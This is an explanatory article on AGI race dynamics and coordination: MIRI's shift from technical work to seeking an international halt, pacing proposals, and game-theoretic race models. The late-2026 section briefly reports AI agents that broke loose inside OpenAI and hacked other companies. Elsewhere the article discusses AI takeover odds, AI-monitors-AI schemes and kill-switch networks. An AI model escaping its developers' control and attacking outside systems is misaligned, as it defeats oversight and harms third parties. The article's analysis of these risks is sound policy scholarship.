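# Coordination to reduce racing before AGI

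## The acute risk period and what would end it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies and at least two states are trying to build it, and one of them may succeed before anyone knows how to make such a system safe. No developer can remove this danger by stopping alone, because its rivals can carry on. Writers on AI safety use the term *acute risk period* for the time during which some actor could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a loss as large and as permanent) by building or deploying AGI, and nothing reliably prevents it.

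A *frontier developer* is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and its *lead* is how far ahead it is of the next developer, usually measured in months. *Racing* means developing AI faster, or with fewer precautions, than a developer would choose if it had no rivals. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, although the US government now often uses "SI" for advanced AI in general. One feared route to superintelligence is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human involvement.

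One proposed remedy is *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Another is a *halt*, an agreed stop to training AI systems above a stated level. A third is a *single global project*, which would be one effort under international governance with the sole right to build AGI. Agreements of any of these kinds need *verification*, the methods each party uses to check that the others are complying. An *embedded evaluator*, an independent assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company, could do part of this checking.

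### MIRI's chain of reasoning

In December 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published its view of the strategic situation in a fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely bring that about, until it reached something people could work on immediately.

MIRI wanted a good long-run future for all sentient beings. Nobody can yet say with much confidence what that future looks like, and MIRI expected anyone who rushed to lock in one version to get both the goal and the execution wrong. Humanity therefore needs a *stable period*, the time after the acute risk period when people can settle long-term questions without rushing. They might use it to improve their own judgement or to fully solve alignment for AGI systems that act with complete autonomy.

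The stable period cannot begin until the acute risk period ends. If AGI has a significant chance of causing a catastrophe within a few decades, people must respond quickly, but irreversible decisions about the far future, more than any others, should not be rushed. So even someone who cares only about the far future should address the acute danger first.

MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would require a *risk-mitigating technology* powerful enough to stop anyone from causing the catastrophe. It did not name one in the appeal, but said that several plausible future technologies could serve. Because it expected AGI to arrive before any of them, it thought the technology would most likely come from AGI systems. These systems would carry out assigned tasks and automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering jobs, which would be enough to end the period.

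That calls for what MIRI called a *minimal aligned AGI*. In MIRI's reasoning, the builder would have to be a careful project with qualities such as good security and trustworthy leadership, and with a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would also have to understand how their system works internally. MIRI compared this to secure software, where an engineer can explain simply why the program has no unforeseen holes. AGI developers would need to be able to explain in a similar way which parts of the system work on which problems, and would have to refuse any modification that left them unable to do so.

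The last step, which has to happen first, is for leading researchers to steer the field towards designs that people can understand and align. MIRI did not expect most kinds of AGI to be alignable after the fact without delays of several years. A project a few months ahead of its rivals cannot take that long to fix its system, so the design has to be chosen well before AGI is built.

The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in the world *if* things went well. It was not MIRI's own programme, although Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that at least two people had read it that way. MIRI was not trying to build AGI and did research only on the last step. The appeal added that no existing project met all the conditions for a careful one, and a footnote allowed for other, less likely paths to a good outcome. The list therefore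 gives no odds of success, but it shows how many things would have to go right together on the path MIRI then thought most promising.

### What "minimal" means

At least two other readers took "minimal aligned" for "minimally aligned", and concluded that MIRI wanted developers to do as little safety work as they could get away with and then deploy. "Minimal" describes the system's capabilities, not the effort put into making it safe. Bensinger described the view as making alignment the top priority, over-engineering the system for safety, and also giving it only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. Each additional capability has to be aligned and adds another way for the system to fail.

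Keeping a system weak is also no substitute for making it safe. A reader asked Bensinger about a developer that knows of a flaw it cannot fix, expects the flaw to show only above a certain scale, and runs the system below that scale. Bensinger thought that anyone who had to rely heavily on this approach with a first AGI would be in a very bad position, since a good plan should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than intended. He preferred a system that never searches for solutions to problems its developers do not want solved. A system that does search for them, and fails only because it lacks hardware, stops being safe when somebody adds more.

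Another commenter doubted that "minimal" AGI was a coherent target, comparing it to a calculator, which is useless if its builder doesn't understand arithmetic and can be perfect if they do, with no minimal version in between. If general intelligence also rests on some simple algorithm, developers may not be able to choose a modest amount of it.

The minimum capability needed is also high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has argued that nothing is both weak enough to be safe because of its weakness and strong enough to stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. His usual example of a strong enough act is using an AGI to burn all GPUs, the chips that run AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch quotes this argument and agrees with it, but draws the opposite lesson, that no single actor should try to end the danger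 if doing so requires such a dangerous act. A laboratory known to have such a plan would frighten its rivals into trying to build AGI first. On this argument, the 2017 path, which depends on somebody winning the race, would intensify it.

### From technical rescue to an international halt

MIRI gave up on that path for its own reasons. By December 2020, its 2017 research push had "largely failed", in the words of Nate Soares, now MIRI's president. After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI changed course in 2023. In an update on its mission and strategy, MIRI (2024) explained that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and that its policy work would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

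MIRI gave two reasons for choosing policy work. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics, though from a very low level. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

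MIRI kept the upper half of the 2017 chain: it still wanted to remove the acute danger first and then give humanity time to think. To remove the danger, it now relied on governments acting together instead of a careful project with a lead and a minimal aligned AGI. The halt was not meant to be permanent. MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, but it expected regulators to struggle to tell when it was safe to proceed. Soares suggested avoiding this problem by emulating human brains on computers or enhancing human intelligence, where he thought the risks were lower and success was easier to recognise.

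Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update. She wrote that research remained the institute's comparative advantage in the medium and long term, and that she expected more from persuading decision-makers inside the labs than from regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter disputed the first reason, arguing that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that so small a group's failure is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. The commenter added that many of them started from similar assumptions, and that physicists who shared a wrong assumption once spent decades looking for the ether. This objection weakens the case for MIRI's confidence somewhat, but it does less to undermine the decision to seek more time, since a breakthrough that might come in ten years is of little use if AGI comes in five.

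By 2025 MIRI no longer saw any value in a lead. MIRI's *The Problem*, which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also posted on the forum LessWrong, compares superintelligence built with present methods to a bomb that kills its maker along with everyone else. *The Problem* argues that the builder would not possess the superintelligence, so it makes no difference who builds it first. It adds that incautious projects would continue even if cautious ones stopped, and that oversight in only the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction at upwards of 90% without an aggressive policy response, and thought that aligning superintelligence could easily take several generations of researchers.

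Soares held the same position in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026) reported that he called for governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI while specialised work, such as cancer research, continues.

### Whether the period has an end

In both its old and new strategies, MIRI assumes that the danger has an end. When it would end depends on how the period is defined. LessWrong's short wiki entry *acute risk period* uses the phrase for the whole period of history in which civilisation could be destroyed, including by nuclear war. By that definition, the period lasts until humanity has matured and spread among the stars, which no agreement about AI could bring about. By MIRI's narrower definition, an end is at least conceivable. Some people who take the risk seriously still expect no such end, and think of AI as a long series of dangers to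 handle as they arise.

Long-run survival requires the risk of catastrophe to end or keep falling, because even a low constant risk accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that good management holds the risk to 1% a year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%.

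Yudkowsky and Bensinger of MIRI doubt that the risk will fall by itself. Yudkowsky argues that if one laboratory is stopped from destroying the world, another will be able to do it six months later, or an open-source group a year later. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) is about MIRI's term for an action that still makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In the discussion under the post, Bensinger argued that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads to a good future without major deliberate actions. The post's author was less sure that one decisive act was necessary, but still thought that many plans that sound helpful would not end the acute risk period even if all of them were carried out.

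The post also objects to stretching "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply allowed that such a delay could qualify if it came with a second plan for using the time. For example, six years would be enough if some other project would secure a good outcome as long as humanity survived six years after AGI. Similarly, a halt that holds reliably prevents the catastrophe, so under the definition of the acute risk period, the stable period has in effect begun. But it lasts only as long as the halt is enforced, unless people use the time to learn how to build AGI safely.

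A critic in the same discussion made the best case against a single end point by comparing AI to a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by intervening at a large fraction of the points where something could go wrong, and by adding layers of defence so that one failure does not spread, rather than by relying on one strong intervention. Heroic firefighters may save a plant in some scenarios, but most of its safety comes from other measures. The critic also expected parts of alignment to become commercially attractive to developers, since aligned systems may perform better, though he did not claim that this incentive would be sufficient. He thought that looking for one decisive act replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Bensinger replied that rules of thumb about complex systems can fail without warning, and that AGI has no real precedent.

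Two prominent figures in the industry now argue for versions of continuous management. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control by using AI to monitor AI, and wants aligned systems to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones are never strong enough to endanger the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, praises Barak's position but objects that, by Barak's own account, the present path leads to a quick loss of control, and the better path needs a cap on the rate of progress that Barak does not know how to set or enforce. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small, though never zero. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) therefore asks developers to slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. Mowshowitz, in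 *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues it.

The two sides disagree most about whether anyone would survive the first serious failure. The power-plant analogy relies on engineers being able to learn from small accidents and contain larger ones. MIRI denies that superintelligence would allow this, because many of the problems do not appear in weaker systems and developers would have to solve them on the first critical try. If so, layers of defence tested only on weaker systems offer little assurance. But if problems emerge in stages that people can study, a halt lasting several generations would sacrifice a great deal for safety that less drastic measures could provide.

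Critch takes a position between the two. He accepts that humanity needs a decisive change of course, but thinks many states and companies could bring it about piece by piece, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is a far more secure internet, together with a network of devices that physically shut down any equipment running rogue AI agents. Yudkowsky scathingly asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Critch had offered the network only as a simplified illustration, but the questions apply to any distributed scheme, and putting many institutions in charge does not answer them.

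Barak's cap, Amodei's pacing and MIRI's halt would all require slower development than racing produces, and no company can achieve any of them alone. The dispute therefore matters less for coordination at the start than it might seem. The proposals differ on how long the restraint must last and whether anything short of a full stop is safe in the meantime.

### Where things stood in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up AI research at one company, and it used internal data and staff interviews from August to October. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's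 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

That 80% is a very uncertain estimate of a share of the *speed-up*, not the share of research that AI does. Anthropic's staff use the models mainly as assistants, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. Outsiders can verify little of this, because Anthropic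 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

AI can also handle longer tasks unaided than it once could, and cause more trouble. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents that could complete software tasks lasting hours arrived in 2025. By July 2026, agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI were hacking other companies.

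Estimates of the chance of AI takeover or human extinction range from 10% to more than 50%. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that without any slowing there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. In lectures the same month, Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can, but stressed that any such number is subjective. Soares puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 50%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. OpenAI aims to build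 an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

These figures differ partly because they describe different events over different spans, but forecasters also disagree. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until AGI, and one respondent said 52. Even people who follow the subject closely have underestimated the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

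## Why developers race, and what changes their incentives

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon backed Amodei's call for pacing, even though research at Amodei's own company was speeding up. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect to lose by slowing down alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when that expectation is correct and what would change it.

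### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which most later work on AI races cites, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

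A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI would be safe. Standing aside is worth s(1 − e). So the follower undercuts the leader whenever

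s − D > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to undercut, which is s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of D = 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.1, but would gain no more from that than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 it gets by standing aside. If the leader chose 0.3, the follower could win at almost 0.2, which beats the 0.15 from standing aside. If the teams minded each other's success less, with enmity of 0.1, the same lead would be enough for full safety with the same technology.

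To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. They then solved for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone, under different assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

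| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

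In the model, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, a result that surprised the modellers. When everyone's capability is public, the winner cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. This doesn't necessarily justify secrecy, because the model assumes that teams choose only once and cannot watch each other, respond, or make an agreement.

### Racing at an expected loss

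Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the risk of a very large catastrophe need not stop the players from racing, because the catastrophe would hurt a player who waited as much as the player who caused it.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates the payoffs simply enough to work out by hand. Suppose AGI costs 1 to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first to deploy wins a prize of 6 and the other player gets nothing. If it isn't, each player loses 10. Deploying first is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −3, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −5. A player who is sure the rival will deploy therefore tries to deploy first, although both would be better off, with a payoff of zero, if neither deployed.

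The expected damage of 5 appears in both sums, so it cancels when the player compares them. Players therefore rush to deploy as soon as the prize exceeds 2, however much damage a catastrophe would do, but deployment isn't worth the risk until the prize reaches 12. Tan calls the range in between the *suicide region*. If the damage rises from 10 to 100, the top of the region moves from 12 to 102 and the bottom stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range of prizes for which players race at an expected loss. Tan concludes that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity, would not slow the race either, since the winner would still take everything.

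Tan examines two ways of eliminating the region. One is to share the prize. In the example, the second player would have to receive about 45% of it to remove any reason to rush, and 49.5% if the damage were 100. The other is to make whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the damage to both players, which is twice what each would otherwise count. No court could collect after an extinction, but Tan argues that the threat of liability can still deter developers because they cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

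Both remedies need an authority that can compel the players, and no such authority exists above states. In June 2026 Kapelko proposed a voluntary substitute, in which a matchmaker would arrange deals between labs. The labs would pool computing power, data and some research findings while remaining separate companies. Each deal would make both labs more valuable, and they would pay the matchmaker a fee out of the gain. Because cooperation would also speed up the labs, Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from the extra speed, making it a Pigouvian tax. The matchmaker would spend the money on alignment research until deployment is safe enough for the suicide region to close. Labs would join if the fee cost less than finding and policing a partner themselves, and a lab that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to later deals.

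The scheme depends on alignment research that does little to make AI more capable. If too much of the research also improves capabilities, each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety, and Kapelko shows that enlarging the matchmaker doesn't help. The fee also has to rise in proportion to the damage a catastrophe would do, but no lab will pay more than it gains from a deal. If the potential damage is large enough, labs would refuse to pay the correct fee and the fund would stay empty.

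### When danger does restrain the players

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about high risk. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g, slower than full speed. A catastrophe cannot happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the current level of safety. Above that level, a catastrophe can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

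A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at the lower rate β. Take the simplest case, in which the catastrophe arrives at a constant rate λ whenever the leader is above the safe level, and let both firms start level and discount the future at rate r. If they race, profits grow at α − β and the catastrophe threatens at rate λ, so a dollar of current profit is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). If both keep exactly to the safe level, profits grow at only g(α − β) but nothing threatens them, and the same dollar is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is therefore worth more when

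λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Below that cutoff, permanent pacing cannot last, because each firm does better by racing whatever the other does. Above a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

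In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and they set the danger at an effective rate of 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing at once. So it races, because it cannot trust its rival to stop when the two draw level. If safety research advanced faster, at g = 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The same danger would then be far more than enough to end universal racing, because firms gain less by breaking away when the safe speed is close to full speed.

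Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies build systems some time before they release them, and in a version of the model that includes this delay, rivals cannot see a new system until its release. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before anybody notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. An embedded evaluator who reports on internal systems would shorten this delay. Information about rivals helps here, whereas it does harm in *Racing to the Precipice*, because these firms can respond to what they see. A firm has little to gain from sprinting if it expects others to notice at once.

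In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, both firms still race if capabilities are already far above the safe level, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. The model therefore offers no reassurance to a developer who believes the frontier passed that point some time ago. However, the model assumes that firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about everyone else's losses.

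### Why the models disagree

A smaller example can reproduce both results. Two evenly matched developers each choose to race or to hold back. Whoever gets AGI first receives 1, the other receives 0.2, and a catastrophe leaves both with 0. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 0.6. If anyone races, there is a probability p of catastrophe. One developer's expected payoffs are then:

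| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.6 | 0.2(1 − p) |
| Race | 1 − p | 0.6(1 − p) |

When the rival races, the factor (1 − p) multiplies the value of both options, so the danger doesn't affect the choice and racing is always three times as good. This is Tan's cancellation. When the rival holds back, racing is better only if p is below 0.4.

Below 0.4 the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint. Both will therefore break an agreement unless they face a penalty for it. Above 0.4 it is a *coordination game*, in which each side is content to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so both mainly need that assurance. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* takes its title from this distinction. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner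 and Moon found a similar crossover in a 2025 model, but objects that the model describes a choice made before the race starts, whereas players today are already racing.

The table also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% with one racer and 90% with two, perhaps because each pushes the other to cut more corners. If its rival races, a developer's expected payoff is now 0.06 from racing and 0.1 from standing aside, so even a selfish developer should stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can lower the risk by slowing down, because the danger depends on how far ahead the most advanced system is. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so the risk stays the same. Much of the argument over racing is about whether one developer's restraint lowers the risk or only changes who causes the disaster.

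### How many racers, and what they race for

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of the total towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. They also found a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as in Tan's suicide region. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size. A limit on chips or money could therefore reduce the risk in one market and increase it in another.

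In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure which pressures matter most. The model follows three labs through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to build up before each new level of capability. Gan calls the reduction in danger from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. A lab accepts the delay if this value exceeds a certain hurdle.

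For the three labs acting together, the hurdle is only the cost of waiting for their profits, which Gan sets at r = 0.25% a month. A lab acting alone needs a much better reason to wait. It counts only its own share of the danger it creates, 1/N with N labs, which multiplies the hurdle by N. It also loses ground in the contest for commercial leadership. The hurdle for a racing lab is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

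where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the hurdle for the labs together. A head start of a year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so the contest does not have to be winner-takes-all to dominate the sum.

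| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed no longer affects the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the danger its own research adds, removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the pressures multiply each other, so no single figure gives the contest's share. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the average falls to 44%.

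These results don't show what drives real companies. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability and chose κ to produce that share. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. No value of κ fits if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. No value fits if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12% either, because the labs would then spend more than half on capability even without a contest. The tiny research share under the common rule is also misleading. Computing power in the model doubles every six months whether or not the labs slow down, so it grows roughly 2,900-fold over 69 months, and 0.06% of the final stock is more than everything the labs had at the start. Gan derived and checked the algebra and wrote the code with help from Anthropic's Claude, and takes responsibility for the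 results.

If every lab has to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs respond by increasing capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, it falls to 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers controls and audits but does not limit speed.

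### Whether the United States and China are racing

American politicians and executives often talk as if the United States and China were racing to build AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects these statements and argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A state can develop AI energetically without putting speed above all its other goals.

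If they are right, the United States is still in the left-hand column of the payoff table, where China holds back and the danger should affect the American decision. If the United States raced, China would race too, which would move both countries into the right-hand column. But intentions are hard to verify, so each government has to act on what it believes about the other. If the United States wrongly believed that China was racing, it would make the same decision as if the belief were correct, and China might then respond to that decision.

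Rendall and colleagues add dangers that the formal models leave out. A race could lead states, particularly weaker ones that fear they are falling behind, to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two sides could enter a war each believing that it would win. A state might also fear that its rival's AI will soon locate its submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures, but a government that fears such a breakthrough may still be quick to strike in a crisis.

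### The case against racing, even for the likely winner

A country or company that expects to win might accept all this for the sake of winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that this would be a mistake. Supporters of racing usually rely on technical safety research to keep the winner's AI under control. Much of that research consists of testing whether new systems have become too capable for existing safety methods to handle. When they have, the developer must hold back, but a race puts it under pressure not to, so the tests lose much of their value. Racing also gives researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability, and to use it in their research, before the next level arrives. The paper concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, and that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most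 of the same benefits with much less risk.

How strong this argument is for a front-runner depends on the agreement on offer. In the payoff table, a side with a 90% chance of coming first expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if there is no catastrophe, and 0.92(1 − p) if both sides race. An agreement that slows both sides equally and preserves its lead is worth 0.92, so it should accept for any p above zero, provided the agreement holds. An agreement that makes the two sides equal is worth only 0.6, so the front-runner should refuse it unless p is above about 35%. The likely winner may therefore object to giving up its lead rather than to slowing down. Gan's common rule has the same attraction for a leader, since labs that all slow down together keep their relative positions.

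### The case for a careful leader

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, and thinks the survival of the free world will be at stake. He calls hopes for an international agreement on safety "fanciful", in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. If others will build AGI regardless, he would rather a democracy built it first.

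The models support this view more than its critics usually acknowledge. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, a bigger lead allows more caution. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 supports a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.3 supports 0.6. The follower could beat the leader with the 0.3 lead only by accepting a safety level just under 0.3, and winning that way is worth no more to it than letting the careful leader win. In Tan's example, the player who refuses to deploy loses 5 while the one who races loses 3. Gan finds that if one of three labs slows to the level of the common rule, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

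The argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety work just when a rival is closing in and AGI is nearest. The lead must also be long enough to solve the technical safety problem, and MIRI thinks no realistic lead would be, as the dispute over its strategy showed. Some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. A developer that widens its lead by racing may also provoke its rivals into racing harder. A careful leader is better than a careless one, but that gives a developer no reason to reject an agreement that would slow both it and its rivals.

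### What would weaken the race

Shrinking the prize for being first helps in nearly every model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average risk from 67% to 42% for two teams that know each other's capabilities, when μ is 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. In Gan's model, halving the contest's sensitivity to a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The most radical version is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once, so that nobody can get ahead. Gan's labs would then choose to slow to the pace of the common rule. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. A company can promise to share its profits, but a state can hardly share a military advantage, so shrinking the prize probably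 works better between companies than between governments.

A larger lead gives the front-runner room to be careful, but developers cannot all have one, and the way the leader gains it can cancel the safety benefit. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, the safety level is D/e, the lead divided by enmity. If a developer doubles its lead from 0.1 to 0.2 by methods that also double its rival's enmity from 0.25 to 0.5, the safety level stays at 0.4.

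Fewer competitors would also help in most cases. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five, so most of the benefit comes from getting down to a very small number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that welfare can improve in some environments when firms consolidate, when they can commit themselves in advance, or when a cautious public developer enters. Full consolidation would leave a single project, which would remove the race among its members but concentrate control of AGI.

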